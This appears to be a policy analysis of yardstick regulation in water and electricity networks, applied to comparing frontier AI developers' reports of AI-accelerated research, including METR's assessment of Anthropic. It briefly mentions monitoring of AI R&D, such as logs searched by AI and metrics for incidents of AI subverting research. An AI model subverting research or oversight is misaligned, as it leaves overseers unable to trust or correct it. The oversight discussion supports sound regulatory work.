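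When the government privatised water in England and Wales in 1989, there were 39 companies, ten of which also handled sewage. Their economic regulator, Ofwat, has compared them to decide how much each may collect from its customers.

Ofwat uses regression models to predict a company's routine costs from factors such as the number of properties it serves, the length of its pipes, how much treatment its water needs and how densely people live. It then expects the company to match an efficient peer, which for water in the 2019 price review was the fourth most efficient of 17 companies. If that fourth company spent 5% less than predicted, a company with predicted costs of £100 million would get about £95 million.

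Frontier Economics, a consultancy working for the water industry's trade body, estimated in 2017 that the industry's productivity had grown by about 2.1% a year since privatisation, after adjusting for better quality. Growth had slowed sharply by the end of the period. The estimate doesn't isolate the effect of comparison, because ownership, environmental rules and price regulation all changed at about the same time.

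Mergers have steadily reduced the number of comparators. The 2024 review covered 16 companies but only 14 independent owners, because Severn Trent also owns Hafren Dyfrdwy, and Pennon owns both South West Water and SES Water. Two companies with one owner still file two sets of figures, but their managers have less reason to outdo each other.

British law treats the loss of a comparator as a harm in itself. In most industries, a merger authority asks whether customers will lose a choice of supplier. Water customers have no such choice, so the authority asks whether a merger would damage Ofwat's ability to compare companies. In 1996 the government blocked rival bids by Severn Trent and Wessex Water for South West Water, largely for this reason. More recently, the authorities have allowed several mergers, sometimes with conditions. One way to limit the damage is to keep the acquired company's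 figures separate, as Pennon has done for Bristol Water since buying it in 2021.

An invented example shows why losing one comparator can be expensive. Suppose the five most efficient companies spend 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98% of what the models predict, and the fourth sets the standard for everyone. If the first two merge, the company at 98% moves up to fourth place and the standard becomes 98%. If the models predict total spending of £5 billion a year, the industry's allowances rise by £100 million a year, though no company's costs have changed. Customers of every company pay for this, including those not involved in the merger. If two inefficient companies had merged instead, the standard would have stayed at 96%.

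A merger also makes the comparison less precise. If firms' figures vary independently and by similar amounts, the typical error in an average of peers is proportional to 1/√*m*, where *m* is the number of peers. A merger that reduces 17 water companies to 16 leaves each with 15 peers instead of 16, which raises the error by about 3%, while one that reduces five AI developers to four raises it by about 15%. Ordinary merger law has no equivalent of the water test for AI developers, so an authority could approve a merger between two of them without considering this loss of precision.

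Some water companies have reported false figures. In 2008 Ofwat fined Severn Trent £35.8 million for deliberately misreporting customer service data and for poor service. In 2019 Southern Water agreed to pay £126 million, mostly in rebates to customers, after Ofwat found serious failures at its sewage works and deliberate misreporting of their performance. This happened even though both companies had to have their data checked and there were similar companies to compare them with. Ofwat examined Severn Trent's data after an employee made allegations, which suggests that a regulator needs whistleblowers as well as statistics.

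The 2024 review exposed a different weakness. Ofwat approved £104 billion of spending for 2025–30 and let average bills rise by 36% before inflation. About £44 billion was for improvements such as new reservoirs and fewer sewage spills, which are harder to compare than routine costs because companies are building different things, often for the first time in decades. Companies also argued that the models allowed too little for replacing old pipes. If the whole industry has put off that work, models based on past spending will count the delay as efficiency. Ofwat did provide extra money for replacing water mains.

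In July 2025 a government-commissioned review led by Jon Cunliffe, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, recommended abolishing Ofwat and creating a single water regulator. The review criticised Ofwat for relying too heavily on comparisons across the industry and knowing too little about individual companies. The government agreed to replace Ofwat, and its January 2026 white paper proposed supervisors who would get to know individual companies in depth. They could still use comparisons but would rely on them less.

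### Norway, where companies could see who set the standard

Norway has many more electricity networks to compare. ACER's *DSO revenue setting report Annex* (2026), from the EU's agency for energy regulators, counts 72 local operators in early 2025. NVE's *Economic regulation* (2015), a page that the Norwegian regulator updated in 2025, gives the current rule for a company's revenue cap:

revenue cap = 0.3 × own cost + 0.7 × benchmark cost

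A company that spends 100 million kroner and has a benchmark of 90 million can therefore collect 93 million, before adjustments. If it saves one krone and its benchmark doesn't change, its cap later falls by 0.3 kroner. The benchmark counted for half of the cap until 2009, when the regulator raised its share to 60% to strengthen the incentive to save.

The regulator sets a company's benchmark by finding the cheapest combination of other companies that could supply what it supplies. *Predictability and strategic behavior under frontier regulation* (Agrell and Teusch, 2020) describes the version in use since 2013, which counts customers, substations and kilometres of high-voltage line. If some combination of other companies, scaled up or down, would provide at least as much of all three for 80% of the company's cost, the company scores 0.80. A second calculation adjusts for conditions such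 as difficult terrain, islands and weather. The regulator then rescales the results so that the industry as a whole earns a normal return, which was around 6% in those years.

Before 2013 the model also included snow, coastal wind and the amount of electricity delivered, all of which vary with the weather. The companies that set the standard changed from year to year, so others couldn't predict whom they would have to match. The regulator dropped these measures and began comparing each company with its peers' five-year averages. This made the targets more stable, which helps a company plan investments that last for decades.

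The change also made the comparisons easier to manipulate. The regulator was now comparing 112 companies with only seven efficient ones, four of which helped set the standard in every year from 2011 to 2015. The average efficiency score was 0.72, and the lowest was 0.44. Because the regulator published its data, anyone could work out which companies had the most influence on the standard. If one of them merged with a less efficient company, the standard could become easier to meet.

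Agrell and Teusch illustrate this with four imaginary companies. Each has a cost of 1 and supplies two outputs:

| Company | First output | Second output | Score before merger | Score after merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 (merged) |
| B | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 (merged) |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Before the merger, A and B together score 0.88. Afterwards, A is no longer a separate comparator, and the merged company scores 1.00 with the same costs and outputs. C and D keep their scores, but if the regulator shares a fixed total revenue of 4 in proportion to each company's benchmark cost, they lose 0.13 to the merged company, whose revenue rises from 2.15 to 2.29.

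Of the 13 mergers that Agrell and Teusch studied, one fits this pattern. Norgesnett combined three companies, two of which had set the standard the year before. The three were scattered around the country, whereas the companies in the other mergers were mostly neighbours that could share crews and equipment. The merger made Norgesnett look about 4% more efficient by changing the companies it was measured against. A gain of about 1% would have left its profits unchanged.

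The evidence that Norgesnett's owners intended this is weak. The company's official efficiency score rose from 102.4% to 105.8% when the comparison changed, then fell back to 102.5% a year later. Several mergers that did not involve a standard-setting company had larger swings. Agrell and Teusch also estimated that Norgesnett would become less efficient as it grew, but found the same for most of the other mergers. They conclude that this kind of gaming is possible but rare, and recommend checking mergers that involve standard-setting companies instead of redesigning the scheme.

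They also considered hiding the data, as the German regulator does. Companies would find it harder to identify the standard-setters, but also harder to learn from them, and the regulator's decisions might lose legitimacy. Hiding the names would achieve less with only five AI developers, since each could probably guess which rival had reported what.

### The Netherlands, where the past stopped predicting the future

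The Dutch scheme had a difficult start. In 2000 the regulator, then called DTe, announced savings for consumers worth 25% of the electricity networks' revenues. *The 2001-3 electricity distribution price control review in the Netherlands* (Nillesen and Pollitt, 2007) found that the regulator delivered savings of 10%, after revising the companies' targets four times.

DTe's *Annex B to the decision approving the x factor method* (2003) introduced yardstick competition for the next period. DTe based price caps on the average change in productivity across the sector instead of giving each company its own efficiency target. The regulator later settled on taking the sector's average cost per unit of output and reducing it each year by the productivity growth it expected. With an average cost of €100 and expected growth of 2%, the next year's cap would be €98 plus inflation.

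The yardstick was uniform, with the average weighted by size, so a company with 35% of the sector's output that saved €1 per unit would lower its own future cap by 35 cents, while a company with 2% would lower its cap by only 2 cents.

The scheme seems to have worked well for more than a decade. *Incentive regulation and distribution network performance*, a study of the Dutch networks from 2000 to 2024, found that productivity rose by 2.6% a year until 2016. It estimates that incentive regulation saved €4.0 billion in total, or €451 per connection (about €19 a year). This estimate depends on an assumption about what costs would have been without it.

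After 2016, productivity fell by 4.1% a year. The companies were spending much more to connect solar panels, wind farms and electric cars, and a new cable costs money before customers use all of its capacity, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that the companies became careless. The study concludes that yardsticks suit stable conditions better than rapid expansion.

The companies had also become less alike. *The impact of energy transition on distribution network costs* (van Montfoort, Dijkstra and Mulder, 2024) studied Dutch networks from 2012 to 2020 and found that solar panels, onshore wind and public charging points all affected a company's unit costs. Adjusting for these factors would have changed most companies' price caps by up to 10%, and raised the cap by around 20% for one company with an unusual amount of wind power.

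In February 2026 the Netherlands Authority for Consumers and Markets (ACM), which now regulates the networks, decided to stop using the yardstick from 2027. ACM's formal decision, *Methodebesluit distributiesysteembeheerders elektriciteit 2027-2031* (2026), gives two main reasons: past costs have become a poor guide to future ones, and strong pressure to cut costs can discourage investment. A few years earlier, the networks had expected to invest about €50 billion between 2024 and 2040, but the estimate is now €136–253 billion. ACM cites an estimate that grid congestion costs society €10–40 billion a year, so a company that saves money by building too little can do far more harm than one that builds slightly too much.

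Under the new method, each company will recover its own costs, as under the regulation that yardsticks replaced. ACM will monitor spending, examine how the companies work and refuse to let them pass on clearly wasteful costs. If it finds that a company could work more efficiently, the company will have to write and carry out an improvement plan. ACM will therefore have to learn much more about each of the six companies, which yardsticks were supposed to make unnecessary.

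### Which conditions do AI developers meet?

The Dutch record suggests that stable conditions matter more than having many firms. The Netherlands never had many networks to compare, yet productivity grew until conditions changed. AI development is much less stable. Norway uses costs from two years earlier because it waits for audited figures, which does limited harm when a power line lasts for decades. An AI developer may replace the models its researchers use several times in two years, so by the time its acceleration figure was audited, the figure could describe a way of working that the developer had abandoned.

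A regulator could ask for newer figures, but it would have less time to check them. Auditors already examine the accounts of listed companies such as Alphabet and Meta, but those accounts do not show how fast research would have gone without AI.

Developers also lack common definitions, though this is easier to fix. Norwegian networks all count substations, and American hospitals all use the same diagnostic categories. A regulator could write similar definitions for AI research, but Medicare's experience suggests that developers would adapt to them. If work counted as automated only when no employee reviewed it, a developer could report less automation by asking staff to approve results they had barely read.

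Of the conditions for peer comparison, a regulator can do least about the number of firms, because smaller developers may be too unlike the leaders to add to the comparison. It also can't assume that developers will be unable to influence the result, since even one of 112 Norwegian power networks may have done so.

A regulator could most directly copy Medicare's practice of classifying the same claims twice. It could require developers to keep detailed records of a random sample of research tasks, including what the AI did, what staff did and how long each step took. When a developer's figure changed, officials could apply the old and new definitions to the same tasks and see how much of the change came from the new definitions.

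## What do frontier developers report about AI speeding up their research, and are the figures comparable?

The most detailed figure for research acceleration at any developer comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, and Anthropic let it examine internal data. The statements from OpenAI and Google that Chan and colleagues cite are much vaguer, so a regulator could not average them with the Anthropic figure.

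| Developer | Figure or statement | Baseline | Method | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models improve about 2 times as fast on well-specified tasks (October 2026) | March 2024 to October 2025 | Benchmarks, internal data and interviews | METR made the estimate |
| Google | AI generates 50% of new code (2026) | None | Company statement | None cited |
| Google DeepMind | An automated AI researcher is a few years away (2025) | None | Forecast by CEO Demis Hassabis | None cited |
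| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher by 2028 (2025) | None | Forecast by CEO Sam Altman | None cited |
| Meta | None cited | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | None cited | – | – | – |

The blanks mean only that Chan and colleagues cite no figure from Meta or SpaceXAI in their introduction. Both companies may have figures, published or private. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on pilot risk assessments. But it called its access to Anthropic's data "unprecedented" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026), so it probably has no equally detailed estimate for any other developer.

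### Anthropic's own numbers

By May 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code, while the 80% covers only production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Google's 50% covers the whole company, including its search engine and email service, so the gap between Google and Anthropic is weak evidence about AI research at either.

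Anthropic also reports that its engineers merge eight times as much code as before, but it gives the baseline as 2021–2025 in one place and 2024 in another. The difference matters because output per engineer was flat until 2024 and then began to climb. If output in 2025 were twice the earlier level (an invented figure), the 2021–2025 average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level.

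Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, calculates from this rise that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output, assuming a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025 (Kwa, 2026). He notes that some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about concise code is a weak point, because an AI that takes 200 lines to do a 100-line job would double the line count without doing more work.

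In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then a new model, as they would have without any AI. Anthropic found the claim plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if the estimate were literally true, Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having no AI but technical staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely.

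Anthropic reports much larger speed-ups on a test in which Claude rewrites the code that trains a small AI model to run faster. Claude Opus 4 sped up the code about 3-fold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that it does not carry over to real training. A regulator could use the test to compare models if every developer started from the same code, but the test would still measure only one task.

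### Why it matters whether the figure is below two

Anthropic has committed to treating a doubling in its rate of progress as a warning sign. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, summarises the rule in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic crosses the threshold when its AI capabilities advance, or it expects them to advance, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must plausibly be due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

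Crossing the threshold has consequences. Anthropic plans to complete four projects by then, which Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*:

- ambitious research into securing its systems against the most capable attackers
- central logs of all critical AI development, with AI searching them for problems
- systematic tests of how Claude behaves
- an internal team that finds more ways around Claude's safeguards than the outsiders in its bug bounty programme do.

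Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the period up to July 15. In the public version, the company said AI had sped up its research significantly, but to less than twice the speed it would have without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that the private report's figures for one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

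An estimate of 1.97 is too close to the threshold of 2 to show whether a developer has crossed it. If the typical error were 0.3 in either direction (an invented figure), there would be a 46% chance that the true value was above 2. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance, but not to zero. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but concluded that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

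### How METR reached its estimate

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times and examined data on benchmarks, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not test the unreleased models itself.

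The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter who replotted the data puts the later rate at 29 points a year, which would make the earlier rate about 15.

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to each other, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Regulators therefore can't treat 1.5 as a safe lower limit.

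METR's overall conclusion that progress is "around twice" as fast is a judgement based on the index and on private evidence, much of which Anthropic did not let it publish. Most, but not all, of the METR team agreed with this conclusion. They said that a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up is weaker still. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI was causing perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring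 was probably the biggest cause.

If progress runs at twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.8 times the baseline. This figure is closest to research acceleration because it excludes gains from hiring and other causes, and it falls short of a doubling. Cotra still thinks Anthropic has crossed its threshold, which is reasonable under the rule as she summarizes it, because the doubling only has to be plausibly attributable to AI. Another developer with the same data and a stricter rule could report that it was below its threshold.

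METR's independence is good but incomplete. It takes donations and accepts no payment from developers, though Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Anthropic could refuse METR's requests for information. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

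### Why equally fast labs could report different figures

Anthropic's index and its threshold use different baselines. METR measured from March 2024, while the threshold's baseline is the period before AI contributed much to research. If AI was already speeding up research in 2024 and 2025, METR's baseline pace includes some of that speedup, and its ratio understates the total effect of AI.

Using an earlier baseline creates another problem. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress sped up at about the time developers released the first reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem step by step before they answer. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the length of tasks that AI can complete, estimates that this length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and has grown about tenfold a year since. The doubling time has therefore fallen from about 7.6 months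 to 3.6, making progress about 2.1 times as fast. With a baseline before 2024, a developer that only kept up with the industry could report that its pace of progress had doubled, even if AI had done none of its research.

The choice of benchmark can affect the comparison just as much. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not plan to release an internal model it calls Model 2. On AECI, Model 2 is only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress at the earlier rate. But on CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the cause of technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, Model 2 scores 62.8% and Mythos 5 scores 50.3%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz suspects that the company built Model 2 for internal work and didn't train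 it in the general skills that AECI rewards. If so, AECI misses some of the progress that matters most for research acceleration.

Benchmark scores can also misrepresent the pace of progress. Once models answer nearly every question correctly, further improvement barely changes the score, so progress seems to slow down. Progress can also seem to speed up if a developer trains its models too closely on the kinds of questions that benchmarks contain. METR lists both as possible problems with its estimate. Epoch AI adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

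Even on a single benchmark, the trend depends on which models are included. Anthropic illustrates the growth in task length with three of its own models. Claude Opus 3 could handle software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could handle tasks of an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could handle twelve-hour tasks a year after that. The length grew about 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second. A reader who saw only those three models would conclude that progress had slowed, but in Anthropic's fuller data the doubling time fell from seven months to four.

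A single large improvement can also look like lasting acceleration. Suppose a developer's index normally rises 15 points a year, and one unusually good model adds another 10. The index rises 25 points that year, 1.67 times the usual amount, and then goes back to rising 15 points a year. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before also fits Anthropic's data well. METR thinks a lasting change is more plausible than a jump alone, partly because of the newer unreleased models. METR gets a lower figure, 1.4, when it includes models from all developers.

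Unreleased models help explain why Anthropic's figure kept rising in the autumn. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in its documentation for a later Haiku model. He says including the unreleased models raises the estimate to 1.9.

METR dates unreleased models from when most Anthropic employees could use them. If every model reached the public three months after that, a trend based on release dates would be three months late but equally steep. A growing delay would make the trend less steep. If the delay rose from one month to four over a year, twelve months of internal progress would take fifteen months to appear in public, and the developer's progress would look 20% slower than it was.

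### What staff surveys measure

Developers can survey their staff quickly, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent thought AI had made their work 3 times as fast. When METR asked how much AI had increased the value of the work, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR had expected a gap, because people may use AI to do many low-value tasks they would otherwise have skipped. A developer that asked about speed could therefore report a figure twice as large as an identical developer that asked about value.

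People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about current ones. When METR tried to repeat the trial, some participants withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and the study probably missed many of the most active AI users. METR (2026) therefore treats its newer estimate as a likely lower bound. METR also paid participants in the newer study $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have discouraged some from working without AI.

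Survey results can also be too low. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as less than a 50% chance. The result would have been the same whether all 16 had put the chance at 49% or at zero.

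METR criticised this survey in May 2026 in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's title named the safety level that the survey would help rule in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic contacted the five employees whose initial answers implied a higher risk to clarify what they meant, but did not contact those who had given reassuring answers. It then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, though one had never directly answered the question.

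METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it had only summaries of the conversations. It also agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, because outside tests and months of public use supported that conclusion, though the survey alone did not. METR recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer option for chances below 1%.

By October 2026, Anthropic's staff were giving much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave these polls little weight because people had voted with emoji and probably hadn't thought hard about the question.

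Twelve and two could still describe the same company. Cotra shows how in three steps.

1. AI capabilities grow because developers use more computing power and because they find better methods. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve by more than a factor of two to double the overall rate. When methods normally provide a share *s* of progress, they must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast. This gives 3 if the share is a half and 2.5 if it is two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes.
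2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so researchers need to keep getting faster to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that they now need to be about ten times as fast.

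Under the first two steps, the figure of 4 from Anthropic's March poll would mean that methods improved twice as fast and capabilities 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. But the result is sensitive to the assumptions. If researchers' time counts for a third of the outcome instead of half, doubling the rate of discovery takes 8 times the labour, and tripling it takes 27 times. A regulator could use this arithmetic to check whether a developer's figures are roughly consistent with one another, but not to convert one developer's survey into another's benchmark trend.

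### Reasons to report low and reasons to report high

Anthropic's threshold of two gives it a reason to report a low figure. Its public statement put the company below that threshold, while the private version left more doubt about whether it was. That pattern fits the incentive, but it doesn't show that Anthropic deliberately understated the figure. But the company gave METR the private version, which made the difference visible.

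A high figure may appeal to investors, because a developer whose AI improves its own successors can argue that rivals will struggle to catch up. Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, according to the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). According to Cotra, Anthropic said in its share-offering document that it "may imminently meet" the same threshold.

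Anthropic's risk report to regulators appears to describe less acceleration than its share-offering document for investors, but both could have been accurate. The report covered the period up to July 15, and the offering document came more than three months later, when the company had stronger models. Investors can also sue American companies that leave material risks out of share-offering documents, so "may imminently" might reflect legal caution rather than a sales pitch.

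Comparing the two documents is still useful because they refer to the same threshold. A regulator could ask a developer to give its best estimate for the same date in both and explain any difference. This would test the developer's consistency without relying on its rivals, though it would miss an error that appeared in both.

Developers may also want a high figure for political reasons. In September 2026, while METR was doing its work, Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Evidence that AI is speeding up research supports his case. A developer that opposes new rules has an interest in a low figure. The direction of any error may therefore differ between companies, and even between one company's own documents.

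### Two candidates for a common scale

Chan and colleagues proposed at least 14 metrics in March 2026. They don't combine the metrics into a single figure, because none tracks automation perfectly and each can make up for weaknesses in others. Some, such as the number of researchers, are easy to collect, while others take more work, such as randomised trials of people with and without AI and retrospective studies of how well oversight caught mistakes. They favour four metrics for confidential reports to governments: AI's use in high-stakes decisions, incidents in which AI subverts the research process, the division of computing power, and the capital share of research spending.

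A regulator could define most of these metrics well enough for developers to count the same things. But a comparable metric may not measure acceleration. Suppose a developer spends $8 billion on computing and $2 billion on research staff, so its capital share is 80%. If it doubles its computing budget, the share rises to 89%, even if AI does no more of the research than before.

Attempts to measure the harder metrics have already had problems. METR's repeat trial lost the tasks where AI was likely to help most, and the results of its survey changed with the wording. Anthropic's decision to drop the check on its computing power suggests that a developer may resist even a metric that is simple to define. A regulator with legal powers would find it easier to get the data than METR, which depends on developers' cooperation.

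The second candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model assigns a probability to each possible next word. If it gives the words that actually follow a typical probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and if it improves to one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Formally, perplexity is

exp(−average of ln *p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct word. Models divide text into different units, so a regulator would have to convert the scores to a common one, such as the average per character.

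OpenAI's leaders suggested this measure for a different purpose in late November 2026. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, where he published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected its use to push developers towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards.

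Kaplan's objections are serious for a regulator that wants to compare research acceleration. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at coding or running experiments without improving its predictions of ordinary text, so a developer that wanted to look slow could focus on reinforcement learning. A developer that wanted a better score could train on the test passages, though the regulator could make this harder by using newly written text and keeping it secret.

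Perplexity also measures how good a model is, while research acceleration is about the speed of research. A regulator could get closer to measuring that speed by asking how much computing power a developer needs to reach a fixed perplexity. Suppose the developer's methods cut this requirement to a third in one year, then to a ninth of its new level the next year. The methods would have improved twice as fast in the second year, because cutting to a ninth is the same as cutting to a third twice. Buying more chips would not directly affect the result. In its May review, METR recommended that Anthropic track this kind of efficiency over time.

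This version would be a better common scale than coding output or staff opinion, since every developer could run the same test. The regulator would need to see training records or have the developer repeat small training runs with old and new methods. The test would still miss most gains from reinforcement learning, and it would not show whether people or AI had found the better methods. Chan and colleagues' metrics, especially how researchers spend their time, could help determine that.

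### Too many differences for five firms

A regulator might hope to take developers' figures as they are and adjust for the differences statistically, as Ofwat does for water companies. Suppose the five developers report as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Developer | Includes unreleased models? | Baseline | Reported acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Recent | 1.5 |
| B | Yes | Recent | 1.8 |
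| C | No | Older | 1.9 |
| D | No | Recent | 1.7 |
| E | Yes | Older | 1.8 |

The other four average about 1.7, so E's report of 1.8 looks slightly high. The regulator then adjusts for differences in method. A and D average 1.6. B reports 0.2 more than that, which the regulator attributes to unreleased models, and C reports 0.3 more, which it attributes to the older baseline. Both differences apply to E, so the regulator expects it to report 1.6 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.1, and 1.8 now looks low.

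The adjustment works only if B and C have the same true acceleration as A and D. If B is actually a faster lab, the regulator has mistaken its speed for an effect of unreleased models and will hold E to too high a standard. The adjustment also increases random error. If each report has a typical error of 0.2, the simple average of four has an error of 0.1, but the adjusted prediction has an error of about 0.32, which is as large as the gap the regulator is trying to explain.

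B also gains a lot of influence over E's standard. If B lowers its report by 0.2, the simple average falls by only 0.05, while the adjusted prediction for E falls by the full 0.2. A rival that wanted to make E look fast could do so with a much smaller change to its own report.

The reports in this example differ on only two variables, each with two possible values. Real reports may also differ in their benchmarks, their survey questions and whether they count only the gains due to AI. If E were the only developer to use a staff survey, no one could tell from its peers' figures how much the survey had changed its result.

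The regulator would learn more by asking each developer to calculate its figure in several ways, with and without unreleased models and from both baselines. The developer's true speed is the same each time, so any difference between its figures comes from the method. E could then report a figure on the same basis as A and D, and the regulator could compare the three directly.

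## How much can a regulator learn from a few developers hit by the same shocks?

Even if developers all calculated their figures on the same basis, they would report different numbers, because their research runs at different speeds and each makes its own measurement mistakes. Peers' reports are a good guide to a developer's true figure if the true figures tend to move together, but correlated mistakes can make a wrong figure look right, because the peers' figures are off in the same direction.

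### What a report is made of

A simple model treats a developer's report as a sum:

report = *m* + *c* + *d* + *b* + *e*

- *m* is the research acceleration that the regulator expects from an average developer before it sees any reports.
- *c* is the common shock.
- *d* is the firm-specific difference. It covers lasting differences between developers as well as firm-specific shocks.
- *b* is bias, an error that leans in one direction, such as the effect of a badly worded survey or of deliberate understatement.
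- *e* is noise, the random error in any measurement.

A developer's true figure is *m* + *c* + *d*. Suppose the regulator expects 2.5 (*m*; all the numbers for this model are invented). New chips add 0.5 at every lab (*c*), and a pause in training lowers one developer's figure by 0.2 (*d*), so its true figure is 2.8. Its staff survey understates this by 0.3 and noise adds 0.1, so the regulator sees only a report of 2.6.

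### What four peers are worth

Two numbers determine how much the peers help. σ is the typical distance between a developer's true figure and *m*, and ρ is the correlation between any two developers' true figures. In this model, ρ is also the share of the variation that comes from common shocks.

Suppose for now that reports contain no bias or noise. There are *n* developers, and the regulator knows the figures of all but one. Its uncertainty about the last one, measured as a variance, is

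σ²(1 − ρ)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) / (1 + (*n* − 2)ρ)

The square root of this is the typical error in the regulator's best prediction. The table shows it for σ = 0.5.

| Peers whose figures the regulator knows | Typical error if ρ = 0.8 | Typical error if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Four | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Unlimited | 0.22 | 0.42 |

When the correlation is strong, one peer provides most of the benefit and four are nearly as good as a thousand. A merger that left three peers instead of four would raise the error by only about 3%. Even a thousand peers would not help much if the correlation were weak, because most of what the regulator wants to know would be specific to the developer.

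The difference matters when the regulator decides whom to audit. Suppose it audits any developer whose report falls below the prediction by a margin that an honest developer would exceed only one time in 40. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve and the peers are honest, a developer that understates by 0.5 has a 52% chance of an audit when ρ is 0.8. When ρ is 0.3, the chance is 20%, barely more than the 17% it would be without peers for comparison.

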